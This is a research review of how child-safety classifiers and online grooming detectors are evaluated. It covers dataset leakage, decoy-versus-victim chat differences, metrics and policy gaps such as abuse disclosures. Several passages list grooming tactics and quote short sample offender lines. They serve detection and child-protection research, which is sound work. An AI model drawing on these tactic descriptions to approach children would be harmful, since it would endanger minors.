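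Some of YouthSafe's false alarms came from role-play. In one, a young person has a friendly chat with a chatbot playing a horror film killer, who mentions his other victims. A service for teenagers would have many such conversations, and a classifier that flagged every fictional murder would soon give reviewers more than they could check.

### The training split and the real snippets

The study's account of its training data contains an error. Yu and colleagues report training YouthSafe on 8,450 synthetic and 1,078 real snippets, but 8,450 is the size of the entire synthetic set, including the 2,124 snippets in the test set. Taken literally, this means they trained the model on most of its test set.

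More likely, the breakdown is wrong. Removing the test snippets leaves 6,326 synthetic and 3,202 real ones, which add up to the 9,528 reported for training. The counts for each risk category also fit a clean split between training and test data, except for one that is off by ten. The stated 80/20 split is only approximate, since the test set contains 20% of the real snippets and 25% of the synthetic ones.

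The researchers don't say whether they kept each conversation entirely in the training set or the test set. If they assigned snippets at random, a conversation of 12 snippets would have about a 93% chance of appearing in both. YouthSafe would then have an advantage over the other guards because it had been trained on parts of the same chats. Even if the researchers split the data by conversation, chats from the same 15 donors could be in both sets, and the language model that wrote the synthetic dialogue received donated chats as examples. YouthSafe's recall would probably be lower on chats from a teenager who wasn't in the study.

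Yu and colleagues give no separate results for the 797 real snippets. If 23% of these are unsafe, as in the donated chats overall, the test contains about 183 unsafe real snippets. YouthSafe missed about 210 unsafe snippets in total, so it could have missed every unsafe real snippet and still reached a recall of 89%, though this is very unlikely. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as unreleased, which would prevent outsiders from checking.

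The model's results without the donated chats are the best evidence of their value. When it was trained on synthetic snippets alone, its recall was almost the same (88%), but its precision fell to 80%, which implies a false positive rate of about 38% instead of 21%. The real chats apparently helped mainly by showing the model what harmless conversation looks like. When it was trained on real snippets alone, its precision stayed at 88%, but its recall fell to 67%. Roughly nine in ten of the unsafe test snippets are synthetic, so some of that drop may have occurred because the model hadn't seen how DeepSeek writes teenagers.

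### Who writes the child's words

Most other child-safety tests for chatbots assess the chatbot's answers, and adults or language models write the child's messages. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* that machine-written prompts meant to sound young often resemble adults' prompts.

*MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) came closest to using children's own words. Khoo and colleagues read 282 prompts from a science class and 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot, and adapted some of them for their test. One pupil had asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" A self-harm classifier could easily miss this question, even though it is spelled correctly, because it doesn't mention death or injury. Khoo and colleagues only analyzed the logs qualitatively, so running current safety classifiers on all 26,807 prompts would be very informative.

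Other test prompts came less directly from children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) adapted many of its prompts from collections designed to make chatbots respond unsafely to adults. Of its 100 prompts for the younger age group, 38 are requests for help with illegal activities. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) based its prompts on situations that parents and teachers had described online. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) used a small language model to invent requests from reports of real incidents. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the scenarios and opening messages, and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the teenager's later messages.

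| Test | Ages | Items | Who wrote the child's words | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | 13–21 | 2,921 | Young people (797 items), a language model (2,124) | Classifiers |
| Khoo and colleagues | School pupils | 299 | Researchers, partly from pupils' prompts | Chatbots |
| Jiao and colleagues | 7–17 | 200 | Researchers, partly from adult test sets | Chatbots |
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 500 | Researchers, from adults' accounts | Chatbots |
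| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Minors | 500, including requests by offenders | Language models, with expert review | Chatbots |
| Kong | Students | 130 | A language model | Guard models |
| Mock and colleagues | 13–17 | 983 | Clinicians and a language model | Chatbots |

Only the first of these tests includes young people's messages as they wrote them, and these make up about a quarter of its items. An expert may find a machine-written message realistic even if a child would not have written it.

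Kong's results are a clear example of a policy gap. Three Llama Guard models caught only 48 to 51% of 65 unsafe requests, but 37 of those requests were about cheating at school. Llama Guard has no category for cheating, so the models flagged more requests than might be expected. All three missed a request for the answers to science questions before an exam.

### What changes when the instructions change

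Khoo and colleagues' test shows how much a chatbot's behaviour can depend on its instructions when the child's words stay the same. GPT-4o-mini refused 4% of the prompts when instructed to act as a "teaching assistant chatbot for children", 56% when instructed to act as a maths tutor for 12-year-olds, and 97% when the maths tutor was also told not to answer anything irrelevant. A maths tutor with that added instruction should also refuse a question about volcanoes, so the 97% figure is not evidence that the model recognized danger.

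Arif and colleagues varied the information chatbots received about the user and had another language model rate the answers from 1 to 5. Adding details that suggested the user was a child, such as a mention of a school friend, raised the average rating by 0.9 points. Stating the child's age range in the instructions raised it by 1.7 points over a question with no such details. Much of the problem was therefore that the chatbots lacked information showing that the user was a child. The added details were about the child's life, though, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of childish spelling or grammar.

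Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. The failure rate on their safety criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9% when the instructions gave the teenager's age and asked the chatbot to focus on safety and discourage emotional dependence. The failure rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, as one would expect if the chatbots had mostly lacked the right policy.

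The instructions didn't reduce every kind of failure. In conversations where these issues came up, the rate of failing to respond stayed at 52% for indirect signs of suicide risk and near 75% for self-harm. The chatbots may have failed to detect the hints, or detected them without asking the follow-up questions the clinicians wanted. Either could happen even when a teenager writes in perfect English.

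When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal or safety limit, chatbots without the special instructions failed more often on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse, by 10 to 12 percentage points. A test with one prompt and one answer can't detect this increase. *SaplingGuard* (2026) similarly criticizes most guard models for judging a single prompt or reply, which misses risks that depend on the conversation or the user.

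### When a child reports abuse

In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) examined the harm categories of 17 safety systems, tests and usage policies, including Llama Guard, Aegis and OpenAI's moderation service. Of 144 categories with clear enough definitions, 104 describe what a chatbot says, 25 describe what a user intends to do, and 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child disclosing that another person is hurting them, a policy gap that could affect children in serious danger.

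Many of these policies mention child abuse, but only as something a chatbot must not encourage or describe. In Egal and Taskin's example, a child asks for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Even a guard that interpreted this message correctly might have no category for it.

The audit covers definitions, and the researchers didn't run the guards on any disclosures, so a guard might flag the volcano message as violence anyway. The researchers did send five invented disclosures to six consumer chatbots, and none of the 30 replies asked the kind of open follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognized the harm when a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, but none did as well when the child mentioned their own situation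 in passing. Five messages are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the contrast is plausible because the first case resembles the explicit requests that safety training covers.

Adding a category would not be enough, because guards usually block or refuse what they flag, and blocking a child's report of abuse could make things worse. Notifying a parent could also make things worse if that parent is the abuser. In the study by Arif and colleagues, the chatbots gave 65 answers to children whose parent or relative might be harming them. About 25% of these answers recommended talking to a parent or family member without excluding the possible abuser, and only 31% explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved.

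False alarms are also a problem here. Egal and Taskin point out that children often complain that a parent yelled at them, so a sensitive classifier could send thousands of ordinary families to child-protection systems that already receive too many referrals.

### Newer guard models

The guards in the YouthSafe study are no longer the best available. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) compares guards on 28 general safety datasets, and both Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard ranked above WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. No published study seems to have tested Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard on real messages from children.

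The newer guards may also make policy gaps easier to close. *TRACE* lists gpt-oss-safeguard as accepting custom risk categories, so an operator could add a policy on emotional dependence or disclosures of abuse without retraining the model. How well this works on children's messages is unknown. Aegis's extra false alarms are a reason to measure the false positive rate as well as recall.

A service can also rewrite a flagged answer instead of blocking it. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites unsafe answers and unhelpful refusals for teenagers, using risk categories based on two of the child-safety tests above. The system leaves an answer unchanged if its checks find neither problem, so any harm the checks miss would still reach the teenager.

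To test directly for a language gap, researchers would need two versions of each real message, one as the child wrote it and one in standard adult English with the same meaning. They would give a current guard a policy that covers the harm, keep the surrounding conversation the same, and compare recall and the false positive rate on the two versions. They would also have to label the child's words separately from the chatbot's. Nobody appears to have done this, so the size of the language gap in young people's conversations with chatbots is unknown.

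## Grooming detectors built on adults posing as children

In most grooming research, adult decoys wrote the child's words, whereas language models wrote most of them in the chatbot tests. Some detectors trained and tested on decoys' chats reach an F1 of 0.99, but it is doubtful how much of that performance would carry over to a real child's chats.

### Where the chats come from

Perverted Justice was a volunteer group whose decoys posed as young teenagers in chat rooms and waited for adults to contact them. It published its chats with adults who were later convicted. *Protecting Children from Online Exploitation* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) dates the chats to between 2003 and 2016 and reports more than 600 convictions, by the group's own count. The archive stayed online until March 2023. Critics accused the group of vigilantism and entrapment, but researchers kept using the archive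 because they can rarely get chats with real victims.

*Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) describes 502 of the chats, which averaged 2,083 lines and 17,416 words, or about eight words a line. The volunteers had added their own comments between the messages, and if researchers leave these in, a detector can easily use them to recognize the archive.

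An archive of nothing but grooming chats can't show how often a detector flags harmless ones. The organizers of PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions, mixed Perverted Justice chats with ordinary chats in 2012. *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) describes the resulting dataset. The ordinary chats came from IRC, a text chat system, and Omegle, a website that paired strangers at random. Some of the Omegle chats are cybersex between consenting adults, so sexual words alone don't identify the offenders. The organizers split each chat at every gap of more than 25 minutes and dropped pieces longer than 150 messages. This left about 222,000 segments, 2.58% of them from grooming chats, with 30% for training and 70% for testing.

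The labels depend on where a chat came from. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (2025) points out that an Omegle chat counts as harmless even if it contains grooming. But a few lines of small talk count as grooming if they come from Perverted Justice.

Most of the field depends on this one archive. *Toward Integrated Solutions*, a systematic review by An, Silva and colleagues (2025), lists 32 computational studies on detecting grooming. According to its lists of datasets, at least 25 of them used Perverted Justice, PAN 2012 or ChatCoder2, a collection of Perverted Justice chats. The review also reports that most models in this field learn from English text, and that slang, regional dialects and misspellings remain a problem.

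The age of the chats matters as much as their language. Vogt and colleagues note that their data contain no emoji. A decoy posing as a 13-year-old in 2006 wrote the way an adult thought children wrote then. These data therefore provide no evidence about children who mix languages or use current slang.

### Finding the offender

PAN 2012 set two tasks, which were to name the offenders among the users and to pick out the messages that showed their behaviour. Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Online Grooming detection employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis*, explain that the organizers scored them with different versions of F1. The general formula, for precision $P$ and recall $R$, is

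$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

The organizers scored the naming of offenders, where a false accusation is harmful, with $\beta = 0.5$, which favours precision. They scored the finding of messages with $\beta = 3$, which favours recall. A detector with 90% precision and 60% recall would score 0.82 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.62 with $\beta = 3$, so PAN scores are comparable only within a task.

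The team that won the offender task first classified each segment as grooming or not, then decided which participant was the offender. It also discarded segments with only one participant, fewer than six messages per user, or long rows of symbols. Only about 10% of the data remained, and several later studies used this filtered set. The filter removes many short segments with no sign of grooming, but a real service can't discard a child's chat for being short.

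Later researchers worked on three more tasks: flagging whole conversations, giving warnings while a conversation is still going on, and labelling the offender's tactics in each message.

### Warning before the chat is over

Vogt and colleagues built an early-warning system, because a detector that needs the complete chat can help a prosecutor but comes too late to protect the child. A BERT model classifies the latest 50 messages as grooming or not, and this window moves forward by one with each new message. The system raises a warning when the model has flagged at least five of the last ten windows, so that a single suspicious passage can't trigger it. The system never marks a chat as safe, because an offender could send harmless messages for a long time first.

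The researchers combined 497 full-length Perverted Justice chats with harmless segments from PAN 2012 and used 60% for training. They measured speed on the 199 full chats in the test set, and accuracy on 1,426 grooming segments and 11,733 harmless ones. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model | Recall, % | Precision, % | F1 | Median messages before a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
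| BERT-large | 89 | 88 | 0.88 | 54 |
| BERT-base | 96 | 82 | 0.89 | 18 |
| MobileBERT | 95 | 69 | 0.80 | 44 |

MobileBERT is small enough to run on a phone, where a detector can scan chats that the company's servers receive only in encrypted form. The smaller size comes with more false alarms.

To combine speed and accuracy in one score, Vogt and colleagues gave a warning after $l$ messages the penalty

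$$\text{penalty}(l) = -1 + \frac{2}{1 + e^{-p(l-1)}}$$

and multiplied F1 by one minus the median penalty. They chose $p$ so that the penalty is 0 at the first message and 0.5 at the 90th. On this measure BERT-base came first with 0.81, ahead of BERT-large with 0.67 and MobileBERT with 0.58. The choice of 90 is a judgement. In chats with hand-labelled messages, it took a median of 90 messages for about 20 grooming messages to accumulate.

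This makes BERT-base's median of 18 messages look almost too good. A typical chat would contain little grooming by that point. The model may have detected early signs, such as questions about age, but it may also have relied on differences between Perverted Justice chats and those from IRC or Omegle.

Precision would also be lower in real use, where grooming is rarer than in the test data, which has 11% grooming segments. If one chat in 1,000 were grooming, BERT-base's error rates would produce about 27 false alarms for every correct warning. Complete chats could produce even more false alarms, because the model checks each chat in many windows. Vogt and colleagues had no full-length harmless chats to test this on, and they don't consider their models ready for use.

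### Labelling the offender's tactics

An alarm is more useful to a moderator or the police if it shows what the adult is doing. *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?* (Cook, Zilka and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model could label eleven tactics. An expert in forensic psychology labelled 6,772 offender messages from 24 Perverted Justice chats, and the researchers used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. The best models were versions of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT.

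| Tactic | Share of messages, % | Recall, % | Precision, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the conversation going | 73.1 | 87.1 | 84.0 |
| Testing boundaries | 31.2 | 76.1 | 69.6 |
| Negotiation | 20.9 | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| Control | 20.8 | 59.5 | 61.5 |
| Sexual topics | 18.3 | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| Use of emotions | 16.4 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| Building rapport | 15.2 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Encouragement | 8.0 | 22.0 | 43.2 |
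| Managing risk | 4.6 | 49.5 | 63.1 |
| Challenge | 4.5 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| Playing down the harm | 3.0 | 38.4 | 62.2 |

The results for detecting grooming tactics are much weaker than those for flagging a chat. Managing risk, which includes asking whether a parent is at home and insisting on secrecy, is one of the clearest signs of grooming, but the model missed half the instances. It did recognize some badly spelled examples, such as "is ur dad gona be home tomoro?"

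Giving the model five messages instead of one raised its F1 score for detecting rapport-building from 61% to 81%. The added context probably helped, but some of the gain may come from how the researchers labelled the five-message windows. A window apparently counted as positive if any offender message in it did, which makes positive cases more common and F1 easier to raise. Messages from the same offenders also appear to be in both the training and test data, so the model could perform worse on a new offender.

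Labelling the 24 chats took more than 600 hours. In their 2023 follow-up, Cook and colleagues had software propose passages for an expert to accept or reject. Rejecting false alarms raised precision to about 94%, but the expert couldn't recover passages that the software never showed. Recall was 52% when the expert saw one passage per tactic and 63% with three.

### Scores of 0.99

By 2025, results on PAN 2012 were nearly perfect. A fine-tuned Llama 2 reached an F1 of 0.98 in 2023. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* reports an F1 of 0.99 for finding offenders with LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta fine-tuned on PAN 2012. An F1 of 0.99 means that precision and recall are both at least 97%. Grooming chats with a friendly tone were easier to detect than those with a negative tone.

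These scores are less convincing because the grooming chats and the ordinary chats came from different sources. The source determines the label, so a detector can do well by recognizing where a chat came from. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) notes that nobody had removed platform-specific cues from PAN 2012, and that this could have inflated scores in the competition.

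Subject matter can mislead a detector too. The harmless chats in PAN 2012 include sexual conversations between strangers but very little affection between people who know each other. Vogt and colleagues found that BERT-large raised warnings on affectionate passages that could equally have come from a chat between lovers. They call this feature "discriminative in our datasets but not in reality". Two 16-year-olds chatting in a relationship would probably set off such a detector.

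### Testing on a second dataset

If a detector depends on cues from one dataset, its performance should fall on another. Street and colleagues tested this with a system that looks for chats between an adult and a child, rather than for grooming itself. They trained RoBERTa on grooming chats alone to judge whether an adult or a child wrote each message. The system discards messages with uncertain scores, such as "r u there", and keeps those with clear ones, such as "um my dad's older", which scores strongly as a child's. A statistical test then checks whether each user's remaining messages lean towards adult or child more than chance would explain. The system flags a chat if the test identifies one user as an adult and another as a child.

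The researchers used 80% of the Perverted Justice chats for training and the rest for testing. They then trained on the full archive and tested on PAN 2012. The table shows their best general setting, with recall, precision and false positive rate calculated from the published counts.

| Measure | Perverted Justice | PAN 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages judged correctly, % | 88.8 | 67.2 |
| Messages dropped as uncertain, % | 30.4 | 26.3 |
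| Recall for whole chats, % | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| Precision for whole chats, % | No harmless chats | 97.7 |
| False positive rate for whole chats, % | No harmless chats | 0.25 |
| F1 for whole chats | 0.973 | 0.960 |

Accuracy on individual messages fell by 21.6 percentage points, but recall for whole chats hardly changed. A chat contains many messages, so a method that adds them up can tolerate many errors. Recall for whole chats did fall with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, from 77% to 61%.

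The recall of 94.4% may come largely from chats the model had trained on. PAN 2012 contains 80% of an earlier version of the Perverted Justice archive, and Street and colleagues don't describe removing the overlap from the training data.

The overlap makes the low message accuracy harder to explain, and wrong labels may be partly responsible. In PAN 2012, 68% of the messages in question are labeled as the offender's, a share the researchers find implausible. By their count, 27% of the judged messages were decoys' messages that the model attributed to an adult. Only about 32% of messages are labeled as the decoy's. If those labels are right, the model misjudged most of the decoys' messages, yet it found one adult and one child in 94% of these chats.

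The false positive result is more informative. The model flagged only 26 of 10,336 harmless chats, and it could not have done so by learning to tell Perverted Justice from IRC or Omegle, because it had trained on no harmless chats. But most of the harmless chats were probably between adults. A child's ordinary chat with a football coach would also contain one adult and one child, so Street and colleagues propose combining their method with other evidence, such as sexual language.

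This method depends more directly than the others on how well decoys imitate children, because it learns how children write from adults who were pretending to be children. Street and colleagues doubt, for instance, that the decoys' constant "lol" resembles how children write now. The system could classify a real child who writes differently as an adult or as uncertain, and would then miss the grooming.

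### Detectors that never trained on grooming

In *Luring as a Proxy*, Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach (2026) asked whether researchers could train a grooming detector without grooming chats, which are scarce and legally sensitive. Examples of threats, manipulation and deception, by contrast, are public. They trained twelve BERT models, each on one kind of "luring" text and an equal number of ordinary dialogues. They tested every model on the 500 longest Perverted Justice chats and the 500 longest dialogues from two collections, DailyDialog and the machine-written Conversation Chronicles, which had also supplied the ordinary dialogues for training.

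Each window held 128 tokens and overlapped the previous one by 75%. Each chat was limited to 25 windows, so the models processed only about the first 900 tokens. The researchers combined the windows in several ways, including a majority vote and a rule that labels the whole chat by its highest-scoring window. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Training text | Accuracy by highest window, % | Accuracy by majority vote, % |
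| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats | 99 | 81 |
| Forum posts from a deception game | 98 | 77 |
| Advertisements | 78 | 52 |
| Manipulative dialogues | 75 | 82 |
| Flirty dialogues | 65 | 64 |
| Online debates | 60 | 58 |
| Marketing emails | 59 | 51 |
| Persuasion for a good cause | 56 | 94 |
| Flirty messages | 50 | 50 |
| Phishing emails | 49 | 50 |
| Machine-written social engineering | 6 | 43 |
| Machine-written everyday persuasion | 2 | 39 |

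The model trained on about 160 threatening texts and as many ordinary dialogues made about ten mistakes in 1,000 conversations when the highest-scoring window determined each conversation's label. Fan and colleagues conclude that hostile language and writing style transfer to grooming detection better than subject matter does. Flirty messages, for example, were closest to the grooming chats in topic but were useless for training.

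### Grooming or messy typing

Another explanation is that the models learned to separate messy typing from tidy dialogue. The decoy chats are full of abbreviations, misspellings and missing punctuation, while the dialogues they were compared with are polished. This is an inference from the published results. Fan and colleagues don't draw it and ran no experiment that could confirm it.

The two lowest scores are the best evidence for it. A model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%. A model that scores 2% has separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped their labels. Both models that did this had trained on machine-written text as their example of luring. They may have learned to treat polished, persuasive prose as luring and plainer text as harmless, and so labeled the untidy decoy chats harmless. A model that had learned to recognize manipulation should not call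 nearly every grooming chat harmless. Fan and colleagues note the reversed labels but leave the cause to future work.

A check in the paper's appendix supports this. The check used BERT, without any training on luring, to classify each conversation by the labels of the most similar conversations in the test set. This was right 99.7% of the time, even though BERT read only the first 128 tokens. Because the check uses the test labels, it isn't a working detector, but it shows how different the two groups are even to a model with no training on luring. When groups differ this much, many irrelevant differences would be enough for a detector to score highly.

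The deception game fits the pattern too. Its players argue in forum posts about who is secretly on which side, and the posts have nothing to do with children or sex. But of all the training texts, they were the closest in style to the decoy chats, and the model trained on them scored 98%.

Messiness is unlikely to be the full explanation. The threats were also similar to the decoy chats in hostility or obscenity, and when a chat is classified by its highest-scoring window, one sexual or aggressive passage is enough to flag it. Such language could be a real sign of grooming, or it could be a second shortcut, since teenagers swear and talk about sex with each other. Cook and colleagues (2023) similarly warn that a detector trained to separate predatory from mundane chats may rely on sexual words and miss an offender who avoids them to build trust.

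Length may also have helped. Nearly all the decoy chats are long enough to fill 25 windows, while most DailyDialog conversations are not, so the decoy chats had more chances to trigger a flag under the highest-window rule. Length can't explain the 94% that the model trained on persuasion for a good cause reached by majority vote.

Detectors trained on PAN 2012 are less likely to be relying on messy typing, because the IRC and Omegle chats are also in ordinary chat style. Running Fan and colleagues' models on those chats would be a simple test of the explanation. If the model trained on threats flagged most of them, it would be reacting to chat style or coarse language. A second test would be to rewrite the decoy chats in standard English, without changing what the offender does, and see whether the model still flagged them.

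If the explanation is right, such a detector would tend to flag an ordinary chat between two 12-year-olds, because a chat with "2moro", "lol" and no full stops resembles the decoy chats far more than it resembles DailyDialog. Children who spell worst or use the most slang would probably get the most false alarms. The detector could also miss an adult who groomed a child in careful, friendly English. None of the studies here measured the false positive rate on ordinary chats between children.

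## Grooming evidence from real children's conversations

Chats between offenders and real children are mostly in police files. *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims* (Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz, 2021) covers 32 articles on online grooming from 2000 to 2020, found in medical, psychological and educational databases. Sixteen used cases with real victims, ten used volunteer decoys, one used police decoys and five used a mixture. Detection research instead relies mostly on the Perverted Justice archive.

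### Victims, volunteers and police officers

Ringenberg and colleagues compared 60 chats: 20 with real victims, 20 with Perverted Justice volunteers and 20 with police officers posing as children. American law enforcement agencies supplied the victims' and officers' chats. Annotators marked the lines that showed any of 14 tactics. The table includes the six tactics whose frequency differed significantly between the groups.

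| | Real victims | Volunteer decoys | Police decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean length, lines | 523 | 1,425 | 257 |
| Standard deviation, lines | 743 | 1,112 | 303 |
| Age difference stated, % of chats | 35 | 95 | 90 |
| Questions about sexual history, % | 50 | 95 | 75 |
| Asking what the child would be willing to do, % | 55 | 85 | 25 |
| Talk of phone calls, % | 55 | 75 | 25 |
| Personal compliments, % | 65 | 100 | 83 |
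| Letting the child seem in control, % | 75 | 100 | 70 |

Earlier psychological research had predicted that stings would be short, because a decoy wants evidence and a quick arrest. The officers' chats fit that prediction, although their transcripts were rarely complete and often broke off when the officer and the suspect moved to another app. The volunteers' chats were much longer than those of the officers or the real victims. For the real victims' chats, the standard deviation is larger than the mean of 523 lines, so a few very long chats probably raise the mean and most were probably much shorter.

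A long chat gives each tactic more chances to appear, which may be why all six tactics were most common in the volunteers' chats. But length can't explain why the age difference was stated in 18 of 20 officers' chats and 7 of 20 victims' chats, because the officers' chats were half as long.

With 14 tactics to test, one or two differences could reach significance by chance. Under a strict correction for multiple testing, only age difference and willingness would remain significant. The other eight tactics, including coercion, role-play and talk of images, showed no significant difference, but 20 chats per group are too few to rule out a moderate one. One expert, working alone, labelled 51 of the 60 chats.

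Ringenberg and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the age result. The victims often already knew the offender, so neither had a reason to state an age. A decoy is always a stranger, and strangers in these chats tended to exchange age, sex and location near the start. Some of the gap may therefore come from whether the two people already knew each other, rather than from whether the child was real or an adult posing as one.

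Whatever the reason, a detector lacks this clue. If the early-warning system of Vogt and colleagues relied on questions about age, for instance, its warnings would come later in conversations with most real victims, or not at all.

### Why offenders write more explicitly to decoys

The volunteers and officers who act as decoys need the offender to show in writing that he knows he is talking to a minor and wants sex, but they aren't supposed to raise sex or propose a meeting themselves. According to Ringenberg and colleagues, they get around this by asking questions.

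An offender's request for a picture, for example, could be innocent, so a decoy would ask what kind of picture he meant, or mention being in pyjamas to prompt a more revealing request. If he used a euphemism, the decoy pretended not to understand it. If he hinted at what might happen when they met, the decoy repeatedly asked what they would do. The offender ended up spelling out what he had meant to leave vague.

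The annotators did not see real victims do this. Victims were more likely to simply send the picture, and the offender did most of the prompting on sexual topics. Victims also ended uncomfortable conversations faster and more firmly, saying "no" where a decoy might write "idk". They rarely made excuses to avoid a webcam or a meeting, while decoys often blamed homework, a broken camera or a parent in the room. Some victims mentioned the age gap as if it were a fault of their own.

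These are the annotators' impressions rather than counts, but they suggest how a detector could go wrong. Suppose an adult writes "we cud hang out when ur mom is at work". A decoy asks what they would do, and the adult's answer is easy for a classifier to flag. A child may just write "ok", so the classifier has only the adult's hint to go on. A detector trained on decoy chats has seen few examples like the child's.

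Decoys also affect which offenders end up in the archive. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* notes that the volunteers could not send pictures or go on camera. Offenders who want pictures or video right away tend to give up and try somebody else, so they leave few long chats. The studies An and colleagues reviewed also indicate that offenders assess risk, arrange meetings and control the conversation differently with real adolescents than with impersonators.

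Offenders can be explicit with real children. In *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*, Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021) analyzed the chats of 38 men with children they had contacted through social media. They identified 72 tactics, which mostly served to request sexual activity, so a detector that looks for explicit requests would have had many to find. The tactics also came in no fixed order, so a system designed to detect friendship-building followed by sexual talk could miss offenders who start with sexual talk.

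### Classifiers trained on victims' chats

In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) found that classifiers did better on victims' chats than on decoys', which suggests that real children's writing is not the main obstacle.

Bihani and Rayz used passages of four consecutive messages, which human annotators had scored for twelve tactics such as coercion, compliments and demands for secrecy. Each tactic counted as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partly present) or 1 (fully present), and the total determined whether a passage's risk was moderate, significant or severe. They then trained three small language models (versions of BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet) to predict the risk level, with a separate copy of each for victims, decoys and police officers. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three models.

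| | Real victims | Volunteer decoys | Police decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1, moderate risk | 0.89–0.90 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.83–0.84 |
| F1, significant risk | 0.39–0.43 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.46–0.49 |
| F1, severe risk | 0.68–0.74 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.53–0.82 |
| F1, average of the three levels | 0.67–0.68 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Out-of-vocabulary words, % | 20.7 | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| Out-of-vocabulary words per passage | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

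(The 0.53 is probably a misprint for about 0.80, the value needed to give that model's published average.)

Out-of-vocabulary words were rarest in the victims' chats and most common in the decoys'. The volunteers who posed as children may have exaggerated how children type. The decoys' chats may also be older and contain more chat-room abbreviations.

Each passage includes the offender's messages as well as the child's, so the 20.7% doesn't measure children's spelling. The published figures imply about 24 words per passage for victims, 21 for decoys and 18 for officers. Victims' and officers' passages therefore contained the same number of unusual words, and the victims' percentage is lower only because their passages were longer.

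Bihani and Rayz attribute many of the errors to unusual words, which they describe as coded language that offenders use to avoid detection. Some of these words may be code, but counting words missing from a list can't distinguish code words from informal spellings like "2moro". The explanation also doesn't fit the results, because the classifiers did slightly better on the officers' chats than on the victims', even though the officers' chats had a higher share of unusual words.

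The F1 scores are also hard to compare between the groups, because F1 depends on how common each risk level is, and that may differ. Bihani and Rayz don't describe how they split the passages into training and test sets. If the split was random, many test passages would share up to three of their four messages with a training passage, and all the scores would be too high.

### The missing transfer test

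Each model was trained and tested on the same group, so the study can't show how well a classifier trained on decoys' chats would work on real children's chats. The 0.68 is for a classifier trained on victims' chats, which few developers have. Bihani and Rayz could have measured this transfer by testing the decoy-trained model on the victims' passages and comparing its score with 0.68. Every passage came from a grooming chat, so the study also provides no false positive rate for ordinary conversations.

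A companion study reports less favourable results for the victims' chats. In *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) trained a model to predict the tactic total itself from three consecutive messages, again separately for each group. The table shows their mean squared errors converted into typical errors, measured in tactics.

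| Passages | Real victims | Volunteer decoys | Police decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Severe risk | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The overall errors were almost the same, but on severe passages the model did worst with victims. An error of three tactics is large because no more than five occurred together in Bihani and Rayz's data. The researchers read the worst cases and found that many contained no sexual words, with the offender using hints and seemingly innocent remarks.

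The gap between 3.0 and 2.8 may not mean much, because severe passages in victims' chats might have contained more tactics, which leaves room for larger errors. The two studies don't show that victims' chats are consistently harder or easier to classify when the training data come from the same source. In both, small models had trouble with risk that offenders express indirectly.

The boundaries between the risk levels are unclear in both studies. For a tactic total $o$, the printed formula gives a passage's membership in the severe level as

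$$\mu_{\text{severe}} = \left(\frac{e^{-(o-2)^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)^2.$$

Under the printed formula, the value for severe risk never exceeds 0.16, and the value for significant risk never exceeds 0.40. A passage has to exceed 0.5 to enter a level, so no passage could be rated significant or severe. The researchers evidently used a different version. The general ordering, with more tactics meaning more risk, is probably sound, but an outsider couldn't reproduce the categories from the printed formula.

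### Larger collections from police work

*Triage of Messages and Conversations in a Large-Scale Child Victimization Corpus* (Subramanyam, Iyyer and Levine, 2024) used far more real text, over 3 million messages between victims and perpetrators. Investigators need help with such collections because one case can involve hundreds of victims. The researchers built classifiers that sort messages into categories such as requests for the child's age, persuasion and sexual messages.

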